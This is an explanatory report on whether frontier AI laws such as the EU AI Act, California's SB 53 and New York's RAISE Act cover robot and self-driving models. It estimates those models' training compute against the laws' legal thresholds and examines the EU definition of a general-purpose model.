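# Whether frontier AI rules cover robots and self-driving cars

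## Robot and driving models, and the two kinds of rules that could apply to them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) say its current uses include package delivery, security patrols and elder care. They also concede that the name is partly a marketing term to distinguish recent work from older robotics.

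Two kinds of law could apply to robots and self-driving cars. Vehicle and machinery law has covered cars and industrial robots for decades. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable AI models, regardless of what the models are used for. Whether these newer laws also cover the software in a robot or self-driving car depends on how that software works and how each law defines the models it covers.

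### From scripts to trained networks

A traditional industrial robot follows a fixed program. *Physical AI*, a guide to the European rules by the law firm CMS, gives the usual example of an arm that welds the same point over and over inside a shielded cell, where everything stops if a workpiece is out of place. Most robots still work more or less like this. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the typical robot of today as pre-programmed or remotely operated, and suited to one narrow sequence of tasks.

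Traffic doesn't repeat itself, so engineers couldn't script self-driving cars and split the job into modules instead. One module found the cars and pedestrians in the sensor data, another predicted where they would go, and a planner picked a path between them. People designed each module and the hand-overs between them. The rival approach, called end-to-end, trains a single large network on recorded driving to turn sensor data directly into a path.

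Language models then changed both fields. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes how driving researchers first applied general vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and later moved to models that output the movement itself. EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo, is a simple example. A diagram in Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini, receiving camera images, a text description of the car's recent motion, and a command such as "turn left", and returning the points the car should drive through next.

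A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements. Perlo and colleagues describe this type of model as an extension of how chatbots work. A chatbot predicts the next token, a small chunk of text, and a vision-language-action model also predicts tokens that control the machine. Some of these models do work this way, but Nvidia's produces movements differently.

### A driving system: Waymo

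Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a working robotaxi uses sensor data to drive. A sensor fusion encoder combines readings over time from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It outputs a set of objects, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode other information the network has learned to extract. A separate vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, processes the camera images and helps in rare situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can signal the car to turn round or take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. A decoder takes the outputs of both components, predicts the behaviour of other road users, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car.

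Waymo keeps two streams because it needs the encoder for speed. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds count. Waymo (2026) still described the same fast-and-slow design in August.

Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big to run on a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that keep most of the teachers' performance, a technique called distillation. The student model drives the car, and a separate layer of onboard software checks the trajectories it generates.

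### A robot system: Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind builds its robot models from Gemini. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system of two models. A vision-language model, the orchestrator, breaks the user's request into steps and judges from the camera feed when each step is complete. A vision-language-action model turns each step into motion. If the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model divides that instruction into segments of a few seconds each. It may also generate a line of text, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it sends motor commands.

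One trained action model controlled three quite different machines in the team's tests (two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid called Apollo) with no extra training for any of them. Some skills also transferred between robots, so one robot could do tasks for which the team had collected data only on another.

The current version of the action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises that the model can control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. The orchestrator tracked the workflow while the action model moved the arms and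 hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the pace of the line, so the figure is weak evidence of readiness for production.

### Two kinds of rules

An AI model is a trained network. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models. Gemini Robotics combines two models in one system. Waymo's system includes the student model, the checking layer, the sensors and the car, but not the teacher models, which are larger than any model in the car. The distinction matters in law because some duties apply to the model and others to the system that is sold to customers or used on public roads.

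Frontier oversight means rules or commitments aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. Typical duties are to assess the risk of severe harm, let outsiders test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties can start before release, when nobody may yet know which products will use the model. Many of the rules apply to a model based on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the main statutes. The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them. They require documentation and, for the most advanced models, steps to reduce "systemic" risks. California's SB 53 applies to large frontier developers, and the state's attorney general enforces it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in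 January 2027.

Product-safety law covers the finished product. A car or machine must meet certain requirements before anyone may sell or use it, whatever technology it contains. In the United States, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, vehicle makers test their own vehicles and certify that they meet federal standards. Under this system, called self-certification, no official approves the vehicle beforehand, though the agency can investigate and order a recall later. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, which is called type approval. Robots in Europe come under machinery law. CMS notes that the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will for the first time contain explicit requirements on self-learning functions and on people working beside robots.

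A single machine can come under both kinds of rules. Freshfields points out that general-purpose models often supply a robot's perception, language or planning, in which case the EU's model rules may bind the model's developer while machinery law binds the robot's manufacturer. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rules. One chapter regulates general-purpose models, and another regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including some uses in products.

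Vehicle regulators also rely on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by the engineering association SAE International that is commonly known as J3016. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the levels in plain language. At Level 0, the car offers only warnings and momentary help. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, with a human supervising throughout. From Level 3, the system does all the driving while engaged, though at Level 3 a human must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can change level during a trip. It depends on the role the design gives the human, even if the human fails to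 perform it, so someone who neglects the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. The scale itself imposes no requirements, and the size or type of the neural network does not affect the level.

### Four test cases

Legal definitions of advanced AI tend to depend on how much computing went into a model, how many different things it can do, or what kind of output it produces. Four kinds of robotics and driving models differ on these points, so they are good tests of any such definition.

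Case 1 is a driving model that outputs only a path or the controls. The closest well-described example is the student model in Waymo's cars, though it is an imperfect one. Waymo designs the student to mirror the structure of its larger foundation model, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that larger model outputting text tokens and rationales as well as driving actions. If the onboard model also outputs text, it belongs under Case 2. A model that outputs only a path is still a useful test case, because it is about as different from a chatbot as a large neural network can be.

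Case 2 is a robot or driving model built on a language model, such as Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots or Nvidia's Alpamayo for driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo works. A vision-language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, uses the first network's internal state to produce the movement. In training, the action expert receives a blend of a real action *a* and random noise *ε*, *z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta* with *t* between 0 and 1, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. On the road, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions for a set number of steps. This produces a series of accelerations and curvatures, which the software converts into a path.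 The action expert alone would look like Case 1, so whether Alpamayo counts as a model that generates language depends on which parts one counts as the model.

Case 3 is a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, often by generating video. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. It generates synthetic camera and lidar images that let the company rehearse events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road. The model doesn't drive vehicles, and its output is much closer to a commercial video generator's than to a steering command, which matters wherever a law regulates synthetic media. Company labels are little help in sorting these models. Waymo also calls the foundation model behind its driver a "world model", and it calls the simulator a "frontier" model in a promotional sense unrelated to the term's meaning in US law.

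Case 4 is a large general model that can also guide robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) documents one, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training on physical reasoning. The model accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so any movement comes from whatever the developer connects to it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model fetched a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Any developer can access the model over the internet, but the terms of use forbid safety-critical work, such as in transport and healthcare. The additional training may be becoming optional. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon, from its newer Gemini 4 family, on several hundred disguised requests meant to trick a robot into unsafe behaviour.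 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

### What "falling through the gap" can mean

People who say that AI regulation has a gap for robots and self-driving cars could mean any of four things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The mildest claim is that a model falls outside the definition in a frontier law. Checking this requires the wording of the law and facts about the model's training compute, range of tasks and outputs. The wording is public, but when the facts about the model aren't, as is often the case, the answer can only be conditional. Even if the model is clearly outside the definition, that isn't necessarily a mistake, since the legislature may have meant to leave it out.

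The claim that a model lies outside all rules is much stronger than the claim that it lies outside frontier AI rules. Supporting it would require showing that vehicle law, machinery law, product liability, data protection and every other relevant body of law do not apply. CMS counts seven bodies of law that can apply to a single robot, so this looks almost impossible for a robot sold in Europe. The claim is more plausible for a world model that a company uses only in-house, because the model is neither a vehicle nor a machine and is not sold to customers.

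A third possibility is that other rules apply but miss a particular risk. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that there is such a gap, but expressly denies that there is a regulatory vacuum. According to Liu, robot-safety standards deal with physical hazards, but no institution regularly tracks which tasks robots are taking over from workers. Perlo and colleagues also find existing policy insufficient, for a longer list of harms. Anyone making this kind of argument has to name the risk and then compare it with the duties that existing law imposes. Liu's finding is mostly about labour, so it doesn't show that existing rules miss other risks, such as a stolen model or a robot that obeys a malicious prompt.

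The last claim is that a firm put its system outside the rules on purpose. Legal texts and technical facts can't establish this, because a firm's system may fall outside a definition for ordinary engineering reasons. Waymo shrinks its models so that they can react in time on a car's own computer, and it would have that reason even if no law mentioned model size. Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use could be meant to shift responsibility to customers, or it could be caution about a product that isn't ready for such use. The terms alone don't show which. Better evidence would be what the firm told regulators, whether it described the same system differently to customers, and whether it changed a design or a label when a rule was about to apply.

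## How much training compute robot and driving models use

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, follows the usual convention of counting only the compute used to train a model's final version.

The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, and the frontier laws in California and New York start at 10^26. Robotics papers often give too little detail to tell which of these thresholds a model reaches. Epoch AI couldn't clearly estimate the compute to within a factor of about 30 for most of the robotics work it examined.

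### Counting operations: a driving model

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first counts the operations directly. For every token of training data, each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token:

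training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Waymo has published enough detail to estimate the training compute of a driving model. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes 84 models trained to predict how a car and the road users around it will move. The models output only movements, so they fit Case 1. The largest had 118 million parameters. The dataset held 541 million examples of 849 tokens each, drawn from 447,000 hours of human driving.

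1. Tokens: 541 million × 849 ≈ 4.6 × 10^11.
2. Operations per token: 6 × 118 million ≈ 7.1 × 10^8.
3. Total: 4.6 × 10^11 × 7.1 × 10^8 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

This estimate assumes that the largest model saw every example once, which the paper doesn't state. It is also somewhat too high, because the network has two halves and most of the work on each token happens in one of them. The paper's own layer-by-layer formula gives about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The team later fine-tuned every model with 10^15 FLOP, which it describes as a thousand times less than the smallest model's original training. The smallest model therefore used roughly 10^18 FLOP. The training budgets spanned a little over two powers of ten, so the largest used roughly 10^20, consistent with the formula's result.

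This model's training compute was at least 300 times below the lowest legal threshold. But it was a research model that worked from a list of objects and road lines instead of raw camera images, so it is weak evidence of how much compute went into the large teacher models that Waymo uses for its commercial service.

### Counting chip time: a robot model

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

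training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, so they run below their peak speed. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large runs, and Sevilla and colleagues suggest 40% for models other than language models.

*LAP* (2026) reports that the final training run of LAP-3B, a robot model, took about 50 hours on 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.2 × 10^14 operations per second.

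1. Chip-seconds: 64 × 50 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10^7.
2. Operations at peak speed: 1.15 × 10^7 × 9.2 × 10^14 ≈ 1.06 × 10^22.
3. At 40% utilisation: about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The estimate would be 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5.3 × 10^21 at 50%. The assumed utilisation hardly matters here, because the nearest legal threshold is about 24 times the original estimate. Some robot training uses even less compute. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) describes a pretraining stage that took two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP by the same method.

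### Adding the base model

Both results count only the training that the papers describe. Models in Case 2 start from an existing vision-language model, which often took far more compute to train. Including that compute can put a model over a compute threshold that it would otherwise fall below.

Epoch AI counts the base model's training compute, because its rule is to include the whole training history of any parameters that affect the robot's actions. By that rule, GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's 2025 model for humanoid robots, used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times the first legal threshold. The robot training alone used about 10^23 FLOP, which is almost exactly at the threshold. That was the most compute used for robot training among the ten models for which Epoch AI separated it from base-model training.

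The gap looks wider for driving. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card for a version of Alpamayo, gives no compute total but lists a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and more than a billion training images, which the software shrinks to 320 × 576 pixels. If an image of that size takes 200 tokens and the model was trained on each image once, training on the driving data would take 6 × 8.2 billion × 200 billion ≈ 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the first threshold.

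Including the backbone's earlier training could put Alpamayo well above the 10^23 FLOP line. Baniodeh and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 14 trillion tokens. If Alpamayo's backbone was trained on a similar number, that training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or seven times the line. The 14 trillion figure is a stand-in, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much, because the backbone would pass 10^23 FLOP after only 2 trillion tokens.

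The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has a 32-billion-parameter backbone, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*. The backbone comes from Cosmos 3 Super, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) says Nvidia built that model from the weights of Qwen3-VL 32B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Training a network of this size takes about 10^23 FLOP for half a trillion tokens and 10^25 FLOP for about 52 trillion. Training on 14 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Language models have tended to train on more data over time, so the true figure may be closer to 10^25.

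Robotics teams can also add a little training to a very large model. *FineVLA* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters to describe robot movements in detail, using 256 chips for about 40 hours, or roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Qwen model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, but training it on 14 trillion tokens would still have taken about a hundred times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

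One reason to count the compute used to train the base model is that a driving model built on it can keep its abilities. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving system that attaches separate perception and planning modules to a vision-language model, and reports that the combined model largely keeps its general abilities. The case for counting the base model's compute would be weaker if the model had lost every ability except driving, although the compute was used either way.

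### The models against the three lines

The table combines these calculations with Epoch AI's estimates, which include base models unless marked otherwise. Calculations that include a base model use the 14-trillion-token assumption.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 | Basis and missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in Waymo's scaling study, 2025 (Case 1) | 3 × 10^20 | 300× below | 30,000× below | 300,000× below | Parameters and tokens; number of passes through the data not stated |
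| LAP-3B, 2026, final run only | 4 × 10^21 | 24× below | 2,400× below | 24,000× below | Chip time; utilisation assumed |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence), 2025 (Case 2) | 6.1 × 10^22 | 1.6× below | 160× below | 1,600× below | Epoch AI |
| Helix (Figure AI), 2025 (Case 2) | 8.8 × 10^22 | 1.1× below | 110× below | 1,100× below | Epoch AI |
| GR00T N1.5, 2025, robot training only | 10^23 | On the line | 100× below | 1,000× below | Epoch AI |
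| GR00T N1.5 with base (Case 2) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 6× above | 17× below | 170× below | Epoch AI |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2026, driving images only | 10^22 | 10× below | 1,000× below | 10,000× below | Tokens per image assumed; no total on the model card |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with base (Case 2) | 7 × 10^23 | 7× above | 14× below | 140× below | Base model's tokens assumed |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, 2026, base only (Case 2) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27× above | 4× below | 37× below | Base model's tokens assumed |
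| Gemini Robotics, 2025 (Case 2) | Unknown | – | – | – | Too little published for Epoch AI to estimate |
| Cosmos-Predict1 7B, adapted to control a robot, 2025 (Case 3) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14× above | 7× below | 70× below | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4, 2025, a general model for comparison (Case 4) | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000× above | 50× above | 5× above | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's full list, which runs to July 2025, has 26 models that can handle objects with a robot arm or hand. Nine exceed 10^23 FLOP and none reaches 10^25. The highest figure, 2.5 × 10^24, is for two Google systems from 2022. One of them, PaLM-SayCan, used an existing large language model as a planner without retraining it. The list omits Gemini Robotics, a serious gap because Google DeepMind builds it from Gemini, and Epoch AI puts even the first Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25. A smaller Gemini model would have taken less compute, so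 Gemini Robotics could be above or below 10^25.

World models come closest to 10^25 among systems designed for robots and cars. Epoch AI puts the largest of Nvidia's first Cosmos models at 3 × 10^24. Cosmos 3 Super is bigger, with one network of 32 billion parameters for reasoning and another for generating video, sound and movement. Just training a 32-billion-parameter network on the data used for the 7-billion-parameter model in the table would take about 6 × 10^24.

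Case 4 is different because the model may not need any robotics training. Anthropic tested general chat models on robots. On a good run, one with no robotics training wrote its own tools and slowly walked a four-legged robot through a maze. Anthropic also found that today's models can't control a humanoid without a separate, already trained movement model. If only robotics training counted, such a chat model's training compute would be zero, even though its total could exceed all three thresholds.

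### What else the count can miss

Generating synthetic data takes a lot of compute, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates, as it does for language models. The largest first-generation Cosmos model helped to produce training data for GR00T N1, the predecessor of N1.5. Training that Cosmos model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20 times as much compute as training GR00T N1. Leaving all of this out understates the compute behind GR00T N1, though it shouldn't all be attributed to one robot model, since a world model can supply data to many.

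Writing captions for training data also takes compute that is easy to overlook. The model card for Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists 1.1 billion captions that Qwen3-VL wrote for the training data. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the captioning model had 32 billion parameters and processed 1,000 tokens for each caption, the captions alone would have taken about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, comparable to the total compute used for Helix.

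Distillation hides even more training compute. Nvidia offers the Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller student models that run in the car. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would take about 10^21 FLOP, about two thousand times less than the estimate for Alpamayo 2 Super. Epoch AI's rule wouldn't obviously close this gap, because the teacher shapes the student only through the training data and its parameters never enter the car.

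In reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulator and is adjusted according to a score, so the size of the original dataset no longer shows how much training took place. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces AlpaGym, software for this kind of training that can run on a single chip or a large cluster. If developers published chip time, it would reflect the compute used, but it would also include the time spent rendering simulated streets, and it isn't obvious that rendering belongs in a count of training operations.

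Developers also use compute on training runs they never release. The LAP team carried out about 200 large runs, which took more than 4,000 hours on the 64 chips, or 80 times as long as the final run. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the first legal threshold, although the final run was far below it. Many of those runs reproduced rival models for comparison, so not all of this compute went into developing LAP-3B. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs also took up less than half of research compute at all three of the larger companies it compared.

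Even an exact count of training compute would leave out inference, the computing a model does in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds covers inference. More inference compute can improve driving models too. Baniodeh and colleagues had their models generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures for the same scene, and found that a small model could match a larger one by generating more futures, up to a point.

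### Is compute a sensible measure for machines that move?

A car can kill someone whether its software took 10^20 or 10^26 FLOP to train. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 70 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second carries about 80 joules. Training compute doesn't measure that difference. Kinetic energy isn't a full measure of danger either, since a slow robot can drop a pan of boiling water.

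Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year. If that continues, a faulty update could reach many more machines even if the model's training compute stayed the same.

More training compute may even make driving models safer. In simulated driving tests by Baniodeh and colleagues, models trained with more compute failed less often. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than a human driver had. The team cautions that its range of compute budgets was too narrow to establish a firm scaling law. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, also found that robot models do better at their tasks with more compute. A rule that applied only above a compute threshold could therefore exempt the models that fail more often.

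Defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as a rough indicator of danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) sets out their case that compute can identify models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capabilities and is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of AI development. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism of thresholds but finds that lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it is an easy way to flag potentially dangerous systems in advance. A regulator can apply the test before anyone knows whether the model will be used in a chatbot or a robot.

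This answer works for frontier oversight, because those rules are mostly about what a broadly capable model could help someone do, and a small network that only steers would be of little use to a hacker. It doesn't work for crash risk, where the correlation that justifies filtering by compute is missing or reversed. A regulator who wanted a simple filter for physical harm would do better to use mass, speed or the number of machines on the road, which are also easy to measure. The argument from physics therefore counts against using compute to decide which robots are safe, but much less against using it to decide which general models need outside testing.

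Compute thresholds are an imperfect filter for capable models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and network designs can raise a model's capabilities with no extra compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has an independent technical way to check the compute a developer reports, or to tell whether the developer avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. A robot model that keeps the general abilities of a large base model is more worrying than a distilled driving model that can only drive. Whether the robot model crosses a threshold depends on whether the compute used to train its base model counts.

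### When robot and driving models might cross the lines

Some robot models passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold years ago if the compute used to train their base models counts. For the higher thresholds, the best available guide is Epoch AI's trend for the leading robot models, which stood at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. Their training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI finds for frontier language models. If the trend continues, the leading robot models would pass 10^25 FLOP around August 2026 and 10^26 in early 2028.

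Epoch AI's 90% interval for August 2025 is wide, running from 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same growth rate, training compute could reach 10^25 between mid-2025 and mid-2027, and 10^26 between early 2027 and early 2029. This range assumes that the trend continues, and there is some reason to doubt that, because the highest figure in the data dates from 2022 and nothing up to July 2025 exceeded it. Starting from GR00T N1.5 instead, the same growth rate gives spring 2027 for 10^25 and late 2028 for 10^26. Robot training alone, without base models, would reach 10^25 only in 2028, and no published trend shows that it grows this fast.

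A lack of data may limit robot models more than a lack of chips does. Understanding AI reports that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations. Epoch AI also says scarce data is a key constraint, and notes that many of the labs with the strongest robot models already train far larger models of other kinds. If the shortage eased, those labs could quickly scale up their robot models.

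There is no comparable trend for driving models. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.63 and the best amount of data to the power 0.44. By that formula, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would need roughly 37 times as many parameters as their largest model and 12 times as much data, or more than 5 million hours of driving. This extrapolates to 300 times the compute of their largest model, so it's only a rough indication of what a pure Case 1 model would need. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from 2025, such a model would cross 10^23 FLOP around 2029 and 10^25 in the early 2030s, but Waymo's unpublished models may already use far more compute than the one in the study.

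A developer could also cross a compute threshold in a single step by switching to a larger base model. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that robotics labs mostly use small vision-language models because these already handle language and image tasks well enough. It argues that a sufficiently capable frontier model might instead control robots directly or greatly improve how labs train them. If inherited compute counts, a lab that put a model trained with 10^26 operations in its robot would immediately reach the US threshold, however little robot data it had collected.

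## The EU test for a general-purpose AI model

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A robot or driving model therefore comes under the Act's model rules only if it is general-purpose, however much compute it took to train. The Act defines "general-purpose" in words, without a numerical threshold.

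### The definition

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, gives the wording of Article 3(63). A general-purpose AI model has to meet three conditions:

- It "displays significant generality".
- It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the firm puts it on the market.
- It can go into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", meaning products that the developer or other firms build around it.

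The definition leaves out models that a firm uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It gives self-supervised training, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its training data, only as an example, so a robot model trained another way can still qualify.

The definition doesn't mention text, images or compute. The Act also doesn't explain how much generality is "significant" or where one task ends and the next begins. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that the Act doesn't define "AI model" either. The missing definition matters for Alpamayo because one of its networks writes text and another produces the movement.

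The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, partly clarify the definition. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* bases it on a model's "key functional characteristics", so what the model can do matters more than how a firm describes it. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of self-supervised training should count as general. Read literally, that could include an 8-billion-parameter driving model trained to predict what comes next in recordings of traffic. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example.

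Robots may test the condition that a model can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. One of Google DeepMind's action models ran three different robots with no extra training for any of them, so it appears to meet the condition. Burden and colleagues mention that cryptographic checks could instead restrict an otherwise general model to one physical device or robot. They don't say whether the model would then fall outside the definition, and the definition's wording supports either answer.

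### The Commission's rule of thumb

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how a firm can check whether its model meets the definition. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

The compute threshold comes from recital 98. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly a billion parameters and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of the smaller models it had first used as examples came from academic groups and other non-commercial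 researchers. The change mattered for robotics because Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Figure AI's Helix both fall between the old threshold and the new one.

The European Commission justifies the output condition by arguing that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It acknowledges that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture.

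The criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls it "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that meets it isn't general-purpose because it lacks generality or can't do a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails it is general-purpose because it has both qualities. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, objects that the exceptions depend on "significant generality", which remains undefined.

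The Commission illustrates the exceptions with eight specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that plays chess or video games and a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" fail the output condition, and their narrow range of tasks confirms that they are not general-purpose. The other six transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, write songs and make sound effects. The Commission says these six meet the criterion but are still not general-purpose if they can do only a narrow set of tasks competently.

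None of the examples involves driving or robots. The phrase "physical systems" appears beside weather patterns, so it more naturally means simulating such systems than controlling a machine. In a separate Q&A, the European Commission gives autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI *systems*, which come under a different chapter of the Act.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The definition seems unchanged, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99* still showed the original wording in September. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists Commission guidance up to July 2026, includes no later guidelines on the scope of the model rules.

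### What the Commission counts as training compute

For the higher, systemic-risk threshold, an annex to the European Commission's guidelines says that if a developer starts from existing model weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. For the 10^23 threshold, the annex counts all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and the natural reading includes earlier updates to parameters that the new model still uses. On that reading, GR00T N1.5 and both versions of Alpamayo would be above the 10^23 threshold.

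Compute used for exploratory experiments doesn't count, so the LAP team's 200 or so large runs wouldn't push LAP-3B over the threshold. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards the systemic-risk threshold, including for samples the developer discards, but compute used to generate data that anyone can download is exempt.

Distillation is the biggest omission, because the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards the student model's total. However, the Commission reads "model" broadly and treats later development by the same firm as part of one model's life. It also mentions distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A regulator could therefore argue that a student is a later stage of its teacher, even though their compute is counted separately.

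### The systemic-risk tier

According to the European Commission, the developer of any general-purpose model must document how the model was built and tested, give firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open licence can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary. None of these basic duties requires a safety test.

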